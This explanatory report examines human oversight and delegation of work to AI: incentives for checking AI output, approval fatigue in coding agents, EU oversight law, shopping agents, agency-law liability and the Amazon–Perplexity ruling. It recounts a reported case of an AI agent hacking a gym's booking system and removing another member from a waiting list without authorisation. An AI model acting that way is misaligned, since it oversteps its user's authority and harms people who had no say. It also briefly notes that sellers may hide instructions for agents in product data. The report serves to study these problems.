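The more experienced recruiters drove the results, which complicates the inattention explanation. They improved on the weaker AI's advice but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when they had a better AI. The experiment therefore mixed two opposite mistakes, overruling a perfect AI and following an imperfect one without checking. It also kept recruiters from using much of what they know, because only mathematics counted. The study is a reason to test an AI together with the people who will use it, but it isn't enough on its own to justify buying a worse system.

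In a later experiment by Dell'Acqua and others, discussed by Lijo, some consultants used a language model on a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but was chosen because the AI handled it badly. They finished faster than consultants without the AI but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the AI too much, or they may have judged its reliability correctly but checked little because a mistake in an experiment had few consequences for them. The published data are consistent with both explanations.

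Replacing the human reviewer with software may not solve the problem. Lijo had an AI check figures in short business briefs. When its instructions gave the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When the instructions gave a rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer of each brief's nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5 per cent of briefs.

### Who pays for the checking?

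The recruiter in the example bore the cost of checking, while her employer bore much of the cost of her mistakes. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker in this position. She chooses whether to give a task to an AI and how much effort, *s*, to put into checking the result. Checking is worth this much to her:

(1 − *p*ₐ) × [(*b* + *ℓ*) × *p*_w − *C*_w] × *φ*(*s*) − *C*ᵥ(*s*)

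The first term is the chance that the AI is wrong, and *φ*(*s*) is the chance that she notices. If she does, she redoes the task at a cost of *C*_w and succeeds with probability *p*_w. Success instead of failure is worth *b* + *ℓ* to her, and *C*ᵥ(*s*) is the cost of checking. This is the checking rule with the loss replaced by what she gains from redoing the work.

In the paper's illustrative setting, the AI succeeds 65 per cent of the time and the worker 75 per cent. Success instead of failure is worth 14 to her and 26 to the firm, and the firm also bears 30 per cent of her costs. If doing the task herself costs her 2.5, the formulas give these results:

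| What the worker does | Chance of success | Her payoff | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task herself | 75% | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| Delegates and doesn't check (poor checker) | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and checks (good checker) | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

The poor checker doesn't try to check the AI's work because she would catch only 23 per cent of its mistakes at full effort. The good checker could catch 67 per cent but puts in only enough effort to catch 58 per cent. Neither worker is biased or misjudges the AI. Both are better off with access to it, but the firm gains from one worker's access and loses from the other's.

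Behaviour can also change abruptly. A faster worker, whose own work costs her only 1.3, does every task herself until she is good enough to catch about 31 per cent of the AI's mistakes at full effort. Then she hands over all of them, and the chance of success falls from 75 to about 70 per cent. A small improvement in her checking has made the firm worse off. (The drop depends on the AI being worse than she is at the task.)

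The firm could pay people for each mistake they catch, but the bonus needed rises as mistakes become rarer. In the refund example, a reviewer who bears the 30-cent cost herself needs $18.75 per catch when 2 per cent of refunds are wrong, and $187.50 when 0.2 per cent are. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* calls this a "human-AI contracting paradox". A firm might respond by delaying adoption, accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps its staff engaged.

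Another response is to plant mistakes, as airports do when they add images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. If planted mistakes raise the error rate from 0.2 to 2.2 per cent, the necessary bonus falls to about $17. The firm also finds out what share of mistakes its reviewers catch.

When people don't check the work they produce with AI, the checking may fall to whoever receives it. In the survey behind *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9 per cent) described AI shifting work onto colleagues, who had to verify claims or redo the work because the sender had not reviewed it.

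### When the AI has a job title

Some companies now put AI agents on their organisation charts, with names and job descriptions. This could lead people to check the AI's work less carefully, because the AI seems responsible for its own mistakes. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass quotes a manager whose organisation has an agent called Kevin. When something goes wrong, people there ask why Kevin made a mistake.

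For *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23 per cent said that their organisation listed AI agents on its org chart. The researchers then gave managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents with built-in errors. Everyone got the same documents, but the instructions named the drafter as either an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex.

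The March 2026 draft analyses 813 managers who completed this task. It found no statistically significant average effect on any main outcome. The table shows how the "AI employee" label changed results compared with the "AI tool" label:

| Outcome | All managers | No AI agents on the chart | AI agents on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score, from 0 to 1 | −0.004 | +0.015 | −0.069 |
| Asked for another review | +3 points | −3 points | +22 points |
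| Responsibility the manager accepted | −2 points | +1 point | −9 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | +3 points | +2 points | +8 points |

The accuracy score combines the share of errors that managers caught with the share of their flags that were correct. In the last column, it fell by 16 per cent from 0.44. According to HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, the July 2026 version reports the same drop in that group and little change among other managers.

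The researchers assigned the labels at random, so the comparison within the subgroup is fair, but it rests on few people. If 23 per cent of the 813 managers belonged to the subgroup, each label went to only about 60 of them. The draft's charts also use 90 per cent confidence intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95 per cent. Researchers who look at many subgroups will often find an effect in one by chance. Ten independent comparisons, each with a 10 per cent risk of a false alarm, carry a 65 per cent risk of at least one. Chance is a less likely explanation here because Wiles and colleagues had a theoretical reason to focus on this subgroup and saw no similar pattern when they divided managers by industry, company size or use of AI.

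Even if the effect is real, the experiment can't show that putting an AI on the organization chart makes managers careless, because companies weren't randomly assigned to do so. Those that did were more often large, in technology or finance, and enthusiastic about AI. The result is a reasonable warning to companies that already list an AI on the chart, but weak evidence about other companies, where the label had little effect.

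Wiles told HRD that managers were "kicking it down the road" when they made the extra requests for another review. But the experiment paid managers for requesting one if they had caught less than half of the errors, and penalised them for it if they had caught most. Some may have asked because they realised that they had done a poor review and the documents needed another look.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

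Experiments like these last less than an hour, whereas usage records can show how people's checking changes over months. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users by default to approve each action, though they could choose to let it act without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from February, reports that both automatic approval and interruptions rise with experience:

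| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | About 9% |

(A turn is a stretch of work between the user's instruction and the agent's stopping.)

Anthropic suggests that experienced users supervise differently, stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving every step of the agent's work. That would be a sensible way to save effort, and the rise in interruptions suggests that they are still watching.

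But users who approve every action have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse at the next prompt. Part of the rise in interruptions may therefore come from the switch to automatic approval rather than better supervision. If people interrupted 1 per cent of turns in sessions with manual approval and 21 per cent in sessions with automatic approval, doubling the share of automatic sessions from 20 to 40 per cent would by itself raise the overall rate from 5 to 9 per cent. Such a large difference between the two kinds of session seems unlikely, so the switch probably does not explain the whole rise.

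Experienced users may also have been different from the start. The study's figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may always have been more willing to let an agent run and quicker to spot a problem. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would reduce this uncertainty.

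Interruptions are an imperfect measure of checking because users interrupt for different reasons. In a sample that Claude itself classified, 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent happened because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

Another explanation for automatic approval is that users get tired of the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of them. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because attentive users would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 13.6 per cent refused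 it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

In the refund example, a reviewer who caught 13.6 per cent of mistakes would be worth the 30 cents she costs only if more than 4.4 per cent of refunds were wrong.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than real users. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, in which case fatigue would explain less of the decline. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most prompts in its product with an automatic check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. In a blog post about the change, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that people tire of confirming actions but wanted more independent evidence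 that the replacement is safe.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of its requests to carry out single actions. People can reject a plan because they dislike it, without finding a mistake in it, but they seem to pay more attention when approval requests are less frequent and concern something that matters to them.

Better supervision, a different mix of users and fatigue could all contribute to this pattern. A user who switches to automatic approval because the prompts bore her may still interrupt when she sees something odd. Neither approvals nor interruptions measure whether experienced users let fewer harmful actions through, which we would need to know to judge whether experience improves checking.

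### What European law requires of a reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other biological traits, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

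These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts.

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

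Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a human signature. Guidance from European data protection authorities says that human review must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court considered who had real authority (effective control over the decision) as well as who had formal authority (the right to make it).

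The right to contest a decision directs checks to cases where mistakes are more likely. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 loans, 20 of them wrongly, and that half of the people it wrongly refused complain, along with 5 per cent of the rest. Of the 59 complaints, 10 are justified, an error rate of 17 per cent, compared with 2 per cent among all refusals. The complainants may also supply facts that the system lacked. But the other ten people who were wrongly refused don't complain, perhaps because they don't know that anything went wrong, so their cases aren't reviewed.

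In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. He also argued that the policies can do harm, because a promise of human review makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and lets the agency and vendor shift blame to the employee who failed to catch its mistakes.

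The testers' approval of dangerous commands supports the first part of his argument, though some judges and merchants did improve on their systems. The second part is strongest when human review is the main reason for allowing a system. But the AI Act also requires safeguards from developers of high-risk systems, who have duties on accuracy, risk management and data quality.

Green proposed that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm, and show evidence that their form of oversight works, before the public or its representatives decide whether to approve it. Agencies could gather some of that evidence by planting mistakes and counting how many their reviewers catch. An agency that knew its reviewers caught only one in seven would struggle to present them as a safeguard.

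## What do people let AI agents buy and do, and who answers for mistakes?

People who shop through an AI agent usually have no one else to check what it buys, whereas a government agency can test its reviewers. These shoppers have to decide which tasks to hand over, which purchases to approve beforehand and how much they could afford to lose on a mistake. The law partly determines whether they have to bear that loss, and courts have only begun to rule on AI agents.

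### Which choices suit an agent?

Abdollahpouri and colleagues propose judging a decision by how well the user can state her preferences in advance, how easily a machine can check the result, and how much is at stake, including whether anyone can undo the choice. A traveller can ask for a nonstop flight under $500 that arrives before 6pm, and software can check the ticket against each condition. Someone looking for a dress for a friend's wedding may not know what she wants until she sees it, and no software can confirm that it feels right.

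Here is how they rate four decisions:

| Decision | Preferences can be stated | Result can be checked | Stakes | Suggested delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the usual printer paper | High | High | Low | Full |
| Book a nonstop return flight under $500 | High | High | Low | High |
| Choose family health insurance | Medium | Medium | High | Medium to high |
| Pick a film for tonight | Low | Low | Low | Low |

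An agent can reorder the paper by itself. For the insurance, it could compare plans on price and cover, then leave the family to choose from a shortlist. The viewer still picks her own film, even though a bad one wastes only an evening, because she would struggle to write down what she is in the mood for.

This spectrum is a proposal. Abdollahpouri and colleagues, who all work for the streaming service Spotify, offer no data to support the ratings, and not all of the ratings follow their own rule. They give a morning briefing on AI policy the same scores as health insurance for preferences and checking, and a lower score for stakes. By their rule, the briefing should suit an agent better, but they suggest slightly less delegation for it.

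One explanation is that the spectrum leaves out how much work the agent saves. Comparing 40 insurance plans could take a family a weekend, so they have more to gain from help than someone skimming headlines. The terms of sale matter too. If the agent books a non-refundable flight for the wrong weekend, the traveller could lose nearly $500, even though the flight counts as low-stakes.

### What people hand over

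The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent. The Indian Express describes a study of hundreds of millions of anonymised interactions with Comet between July and October 2025. The study counted a query as "agentic" only if the agent took control of the browser or acted on an outside application, which excluded ordinary searches. Of the agentic queries, 55 per cent were for personal use, 30 per cent for work and 16 per cent for education. People mostly delegated mundane tasks, such as researching and editing documents, searching for products and managing account settings.

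These are records of what people did, so they are better evidence of behaviour than a survey. But an agent that searches for a product hasn't necessarily bought it, and the figures leave out tasks that people considered delegating but kept for themselves. Comet was new, and its first users were probably keener on technology than most people. The data end about a year before OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, so they are little help in predicting how people behave when an agent can pay.

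According to The Paypers, the company Zeta surveyed 2,000 American adults who already use AI for shopping. Although 92 per cent were confident in AI's recommendations, only 9 per cent would let it buy holiday gifts within a budget without checking each gift themselves. Another 50 per cent would let it buy if they approved each purchase first, and 40 per cent would rather complete the purchase themselves.

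People can be confident in AI recommendations and still refuse to let AI buy things for them. In Zeta's survey, 94 per cent of respondents cross-check what AI tells them about products at least sometimes, so they may be confident in its suggestions partly because they check them. Gifts are also harder to delegate than many purchases. Abdollahpouri and colleagues rate a sister's birthday present low on both how easily people can state their preferences and how easily they can check the result, so the 9 per cent figure doesn't show how many people would let an agent reorder paper.

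Although 59 per cent of respondents would let AI buy gifts, with or without approving each one, 77 per cent would not give an AI agent their card details and address to make purchases. If everyone answered both questions, at least 36 per cent would let AI buy gifts but wouldn't give it these details. They may have expected a payment service to hold the card, or may not have thought about how the purchase would work.

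In a Signicat survey of European consumers, reported by IT-Online, 19 per cent would trust AI to make a small purchase and 8 per cent a large one. The difference suggests that people trust AI less when more money is at stake, but about four in five would not trust it even with the small purchase. Some may want to make the decision themselves, as people did in the experiments on control. Others may worry about fraud, or see no point in delegating something that takes a minute.

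Zeta and Signicat both sell technology to businesses, so they have a commercial interest in the results. Signicat, which sells identity checks, concludes that shops and banks need to verify who is acting and what they are allowed to do. Zeta found that 73 per cent of people would choose a brand's own AI shopping service over a general assistant, though it notes that this is only a stated preference.

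In *Assistant or Actor*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) found similar caution when they asked 64 Virginia Tech students how much control they liked to keep when delegating to automated systems. Only 6 per cent preferred full delegation and 5 per cent full manual control, while 42 per cent were comfortable sharing control and 33 per cent preferred mostly manual control with occasional help. Most were studying computer science and 70 per cent used AI tools daily, so their caution probably wasn't due to unfamiliarity with the technology.

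All these surveys ask about imagined or general situations. In the charity experiment by Hüholt and Szech, people were slightly more willing to let an AI make a decision when it was real than when it was hypothetical, so surveys may understate how much people will delegate. People may also delegate without deciding to, as when someone who says she would never use an AI agent already reads a morning briefing that one prepared. Stefano Puntoni, a marketing professor at Wharton, told The Indian Express that adoption could happen gradually as companies add automated features to products people already use.

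### How an agent picks from the options

A user who approves each purchase still depends on how the agent chose it. Rothschild and colleagues describe early experiments with simulated marketplaces in which AI agents represented both buyers and sellers. The agents strongly favoured early offers, which gave fast sellers an advantage over better ones. Small changes in how a marketplace displayed or ranked options could change the outcome considerably. Rothschild and colleagues say it is unclear how far these patterns would hold with other models and instructions.

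Suppose five sellers each offer a shopper a kettle, and each kettle would leave her anywhere from $0 to $20 better off, with every amount equally likely. The best of the five would leave her $16.67 better off on average, and the first to arrive $10. An agent that takes the first offer half the time and the best offer otherwise gets her an average of $13.33. If it asks for her approval, she will see a decent kettle at a fair price and probably say yes. She would have to look at the other four offers to notice when the agent had missed a better one, which costs her $3.33 per purchase on average.

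Sellers will probably adapt to whatever agents favour. If agents favour fast replies, sellers have a reason to reply faster instead of making better products. Abdollahpouri and colleagues also warn that sellers may exaggerate the product data that agents read, or hide instructions in it.

Advertising will probably change, because a sponsored listing loses much of its value if no person sees it. Rothschild and colleagues suggest that sellers might instead pay part of the cost of an agent's search. In Zeta's survey, 58 per cent of shoppers said they would trust a recommendation less if they learned that a brand had paid for it. That gives an agent's maker a reason not to disclose such payments unless a law or a competitor forces it to.

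### Regret without a wrong answer

People can also object to something an agent did well. Pochampally and colleagues asked 20 computer science undergraduates to complete five tasks with OpenClaw, a free AI agent that runs on the user's own computer and can read and write files, browse the web and send messages. The researchers used made-up documents and a test email account. After each task, the students rated several things from 1 to 5:

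| Task | How well it went | Trust in the agent | Wanted it to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the right version of an assignment to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

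All 20 students complained that the agent had sent the email without asking, although most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning regret over an action the user would not have authorised, even if the agent did it well. It also appeared in the schedule task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file on the computer without telling them.

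High stakes alone don't explain the reaction to the email. Submitting the wrong version of an assignment could lower a student's grade, but the agent only identified the file, and the student could check it before submitting it. The email went to another person and could not be recalled. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks differ in other ways too, so the study can't show which difference mattered most.

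It is also debatable whether the email was unauthorised. The task was to write and send it, and one student admitted telling the agent to send it but still thought the agent should have waited for a review. People seem to expect a last chance to stop something irreversible even after they have asked for it. The email task also went worst, so the email's quality may have contributed to the regret. And the students were asked about the most confusing or risky part of each task, which invites complaints.

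When asked what safeguards they wanted, 15 of the 20 chose better previews and 13 chose stronger confirmation prompts. Confirmation prompts may offer limited protection in practice, since users of coding agents tend to approve nearly every prompt once there are many. Pochampally and colleagues suggest setting permissions by type of action, so that an agent might always ask before sending an email but never before searching files. If users took the time to choose these settings, they could focus their attention on actions that affect other people.

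### A place in the gym class

In August 2026, The Indian Express reported that an Australian man using OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude model had asked his AI agent to help him move up the waiting list for a gym class. By his account, the agent exploited weaknesses in the gym's software, made reservations weeks before bookings opened and removed someone ahead of him from the waiting list. He had not authorised it to get him a place by any means necessary.

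The agent understood the goal, and the user might well have been pleased with the result if he hadn't learned how the agent achieved it. A spending cap wouldn't have helped, because the agent didn't need to overspend. A confirmation prompt would have helped only if it described the step accurately. He would probably have readily approved "Book Tuesday's class?", but "Remove another member from the waiting list?" might have stopped him.

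Tomašev and colleagues describe this kind of problem using the "zone of indifference", an idea from research on organisations that refers to the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without questioning them. They argue that for a current AI system, the zone includes nearly anything that doesn't trigger a safety filter, and a request to move up a waiting list sounds harmless. They want agents to recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to stop and ask. Agents would have to ask selectively, because one that asked about everything would save its user no work.

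The person removed from the list had no say in this. Dowding and Taylor distinguish harm to people who choose to use an algorithm from harm to people who had no part in that choice. A user has more reason to guard against an agent that wastes his money than against one that gets him a place by taking someone else's.

### What takes the place of incentives

An employer can discourage a human assistant from such behaviour by threatening to fire them. Software has no pay or job to lose, so users and companies instead limit what it can do and make its mistakes easier to fix.

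Spending caps are the simplest limit, and both ChatGPT Wallet and Walmart's Agent Profiles offer or plan to offer them. A cap on each purchase doesn't limit total spending. An agent limited to $50 per purchase can still spend $2,000 by making 40 purchases. Adding a monthly limit of $200 keeps the total to $200 a month, as long as the payment company enforces the limit rather than relying on the agent to obey it. As in the theory of capped losses, the user doesn't need to know why the agent might go wrong, but the cap doesn't make the agent spend the $200 well.

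Refunds reduce the cost of each mistake. Suppose an agent buys the wrong item one time in 20, each item costs $80, and the wrong one is useless to the customer. If she can't return it, she loses an average of $4 per purchase, so it is worth spending $1 of her time to check each order first. If she can return it at a cost of $10, she loses only 50 cents on average, so she does better to skip the check and return the wrong items. This works only if she sees what arrives. If the agent sends a gift straight to someone else, the recipient probably won't tell her it was the wrong item.

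Actions that can't be undone have to be checked beforehand. Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter limits on authority and liability for irreversible tasks such as making a financial trade, deleting a database or sending an email outside the organisation. An agent could prepare all of these without permission and ask only before the final step. The Wharton Blueprint for AI Agent Adoption, which Puntoni co-wrote, recommends letting users edit, pause, stop or reverse what an agent does. It cites research suggesting that people are most willing to adopt agents with moderate autonomy, because too little makes an agent less useful and too much makes people feel they've lost control.

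Logs help after something has gone wrong. The gym could use a record of the agent's commands to see who was removed from the list and when, which would help it restore that person's place and establish who was at fault. But a log of every file the agent opens will soon be too long for anyone to read. A language model's written reasoning may not match what led it to act, so its commands are better evidence.

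### What agency law would ask of an agent

Refunds and liability also give companies a reason to prevent mistakes. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) uses agency law, the rules about people who act on behalf of others, to work out who should pay for mistakes. He takes the American rules mainly from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary for judges and lawyers.

A human agent has to follow lawful instructions, stay within the authority the principal has given, and tell the principal important facts. The agent also has a duty of loyalty. Instructions are never complete, so the agent must interpret them reasonably and sometimes ask what the principal wants. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a shopping site. The user hasn't said which customers the agent may target or how it may advertise, so the agent has to use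 its discretion.

These duties fit the earlier examples surprisingly well. If the man had asked a human assistant to get him up a waiting list, the assistant could not reasonably have taken this as permission to tamper with the gym's software. A human buyer who secretly took a commission from a kettle maker would breach the duty of loyalty. If the maker of a shopping agent took the commission instead, the software itself would gain nothing, but the customer would face the same conflict of interest.

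Kolt argues that the usual ways of enforcing such duties work poorly on software. People can't easily monitor something that acts at great speed and scale, and using other AI agents to monitor it reintroduces the same weaknesses. Financial penalties would only work on an agent that cares about money. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who points out that building such an agent would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to solve.

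Under current American law, the duties don't apply to AI agents. The *Restatement* says that a computer program can't be a principal or an agent, and treats programs as tools of the people who use them. It describes this as the position "at present", which leaves room for change. Kolt uses agency law to identify problems that new rules would need to solve, and doesn't claim that courts should apply it directly.

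Some scholars think applying agency law directly would make matters worse. A principal is generally not liable for what an agent does beyond its authority, and Simon Chesterman argues that this makes agency law least useful when an AI acts outside its user's control. The man at the gym could say he never authorised hacking. If a human assistant had done the hacking, the gym could sue the assistant, but an AI agent has no money and can't be sued. Oliver adds that if liability depends on control, companies could escape it by controlling their agents less.

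Treating an AI agent as a tool avoids a gap in responsibility because a person or company has to answer for its mistakes, but it doesn't settle which one. It could be the developer that trains the model or builds the agent, the deployer that offers it to customers or uses it in a business, or the user who gives it instructions. Kolt proposes dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right.

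Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI agent books a non-refundable $400 flight for the wrong date once in every 200 bookings, an average loss of $2 per booking. A traveller who checks every booking would catch 90 per cent of the mistakes and save an average of $1.80 per booking, but each check takes $3 worth of her time. The developer could add an automatic date check that costs 5 cents per booking and catches 80 per cent of the mistakes. If the traveller bears the loss, checking costs her more than it saves, and the developer has little reason to add the automatic check unless customers notice which agents make fewer mistakes. If the developer bears the loss, it adds the check, and the total cost falls from $2 per booking to 45 cents.

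If the developer had to pay for every mistake, the traveller would have less reason to say clearly which Friday she meant. Responsibility is even harder to assign in the gym case. Anthropic could change the model and has money to pay for damage, the people who maintain OpenClaw could add a warning before risky commands, and the user could have written a narrower instruction. There may have been no separate deployer to hold responsible, because OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer.

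Under the *Restatement*, a principal can be liable for carelessly choosing, training or supervising an agent, and Kolt suggests a similar rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. The existing rule covers only foreseeable harm, which may be too narrow for software that often behaves in ways its makers didn't expect. It becomes less narrow with each incident, though, because similar harm is then easier to foresee. Under another rule, agents with special skills must take more care. Kolt warns that if this rule applied to AI, wealthy developers might avoid building specialised agents and leave them to smaller companies that would make them less safe.

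### Institutions that vouch for agents

A lawsuit comes after the harm, and few people would sue over a purchase as small as a kettle. Dowding and Taylor argue that users need institutions to help them judge an agent before they rely on it. A company might reasonably keep its ranking formula secret to stop sellers from exploiting it, but it could still show the formula to trusted auditors. If a learned system is too complex for experts to follow, the auditors would have to test what it does.

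An auditor could give a shopping agent 1,000 shopping lists, change the order in which the offers arrive and count how often the agent's choice changes. No single customer could do that, because she sees only her own purchases. The auditor could also add sponsored offers, or give several companies' agents the same lists and publish how much each company's customers would lose. Rothschild and colleagues consider a reliable way to verify agents essential for large-scale delegation.

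Audits can fail too. Earlier audits of Facebook and Instagram confirmed that a control existed without testing whether it worked. Giving users better information also does little to protect other people, and Dowding and Taylor deliberately set aside harm to third parties. For example, a man who reads that one agent is unusually good at getting gym places might choose it for that reason, even if other people lose out. Kolt therefore argues that AI agents should serve interests beyond their users', though that makes the duty of loyalty harder to define.

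### Who is at the door when an agent goes shopping?

The leading American case on shopping agents is about access to a store, not compensation for a bad purchase. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity because the agent in its Comet browser could log in to customers' Amazon accounts and place orders. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon had already told Perplexity that its AI products weren't authorised to use the store, and Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the agent.

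Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon's site. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the judge thought Amazon was likely to win because it hadn't authorised Perplexity's access, even if its customers had.

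The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, overturned that order on 4 August. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claim against Perplexity because Perplexity's users, with the agent's help, were the ones who "accessed" Amazon. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's description of the agent, which takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. The court emphasised that the agent depends on the user's direction as well as on those instructions.

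Perplexity claimed that Amazon objected to AI agents because they "don't have eyeballs" to see its advertisements, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon said that Perplexity's agent posed security risks. It had also complained about having to filter out AI traffic before charging advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. Both companies could be right, since an agent can pose security risks and also reduce advertising revenue.

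Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place in September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The case is back in the district court. The appeals court limited its decision to the evidence before it and, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*, set no wider principle about AI agents or liability in other situations.

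The decision helps customers who want to use their own agent in a shop that would rather keep it out. But if the user is the one who accesses a website, a court might also hold the user responsible for what the agent does there. By that reasoning, the man in Australia, not Anthropic, accessed the gym's booking system. A court could still distinguish the two cases, because Comet's users had asked for a purchase, while the man hadn't asked his agent to break in. Australian courts also don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit.

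Perplexity has refused to label its agent, but Kolt discusses a proposal for AI agents to carry identifiers, which would help a gym or shop trace an action to the person responsible. A shop could also use the identifier to turn away any agent that ignores its advertisements or compares its prices with a rival's. Lawmakers who require labels may therefore also have to decide when a shop can refuse an agent sent by a customer.
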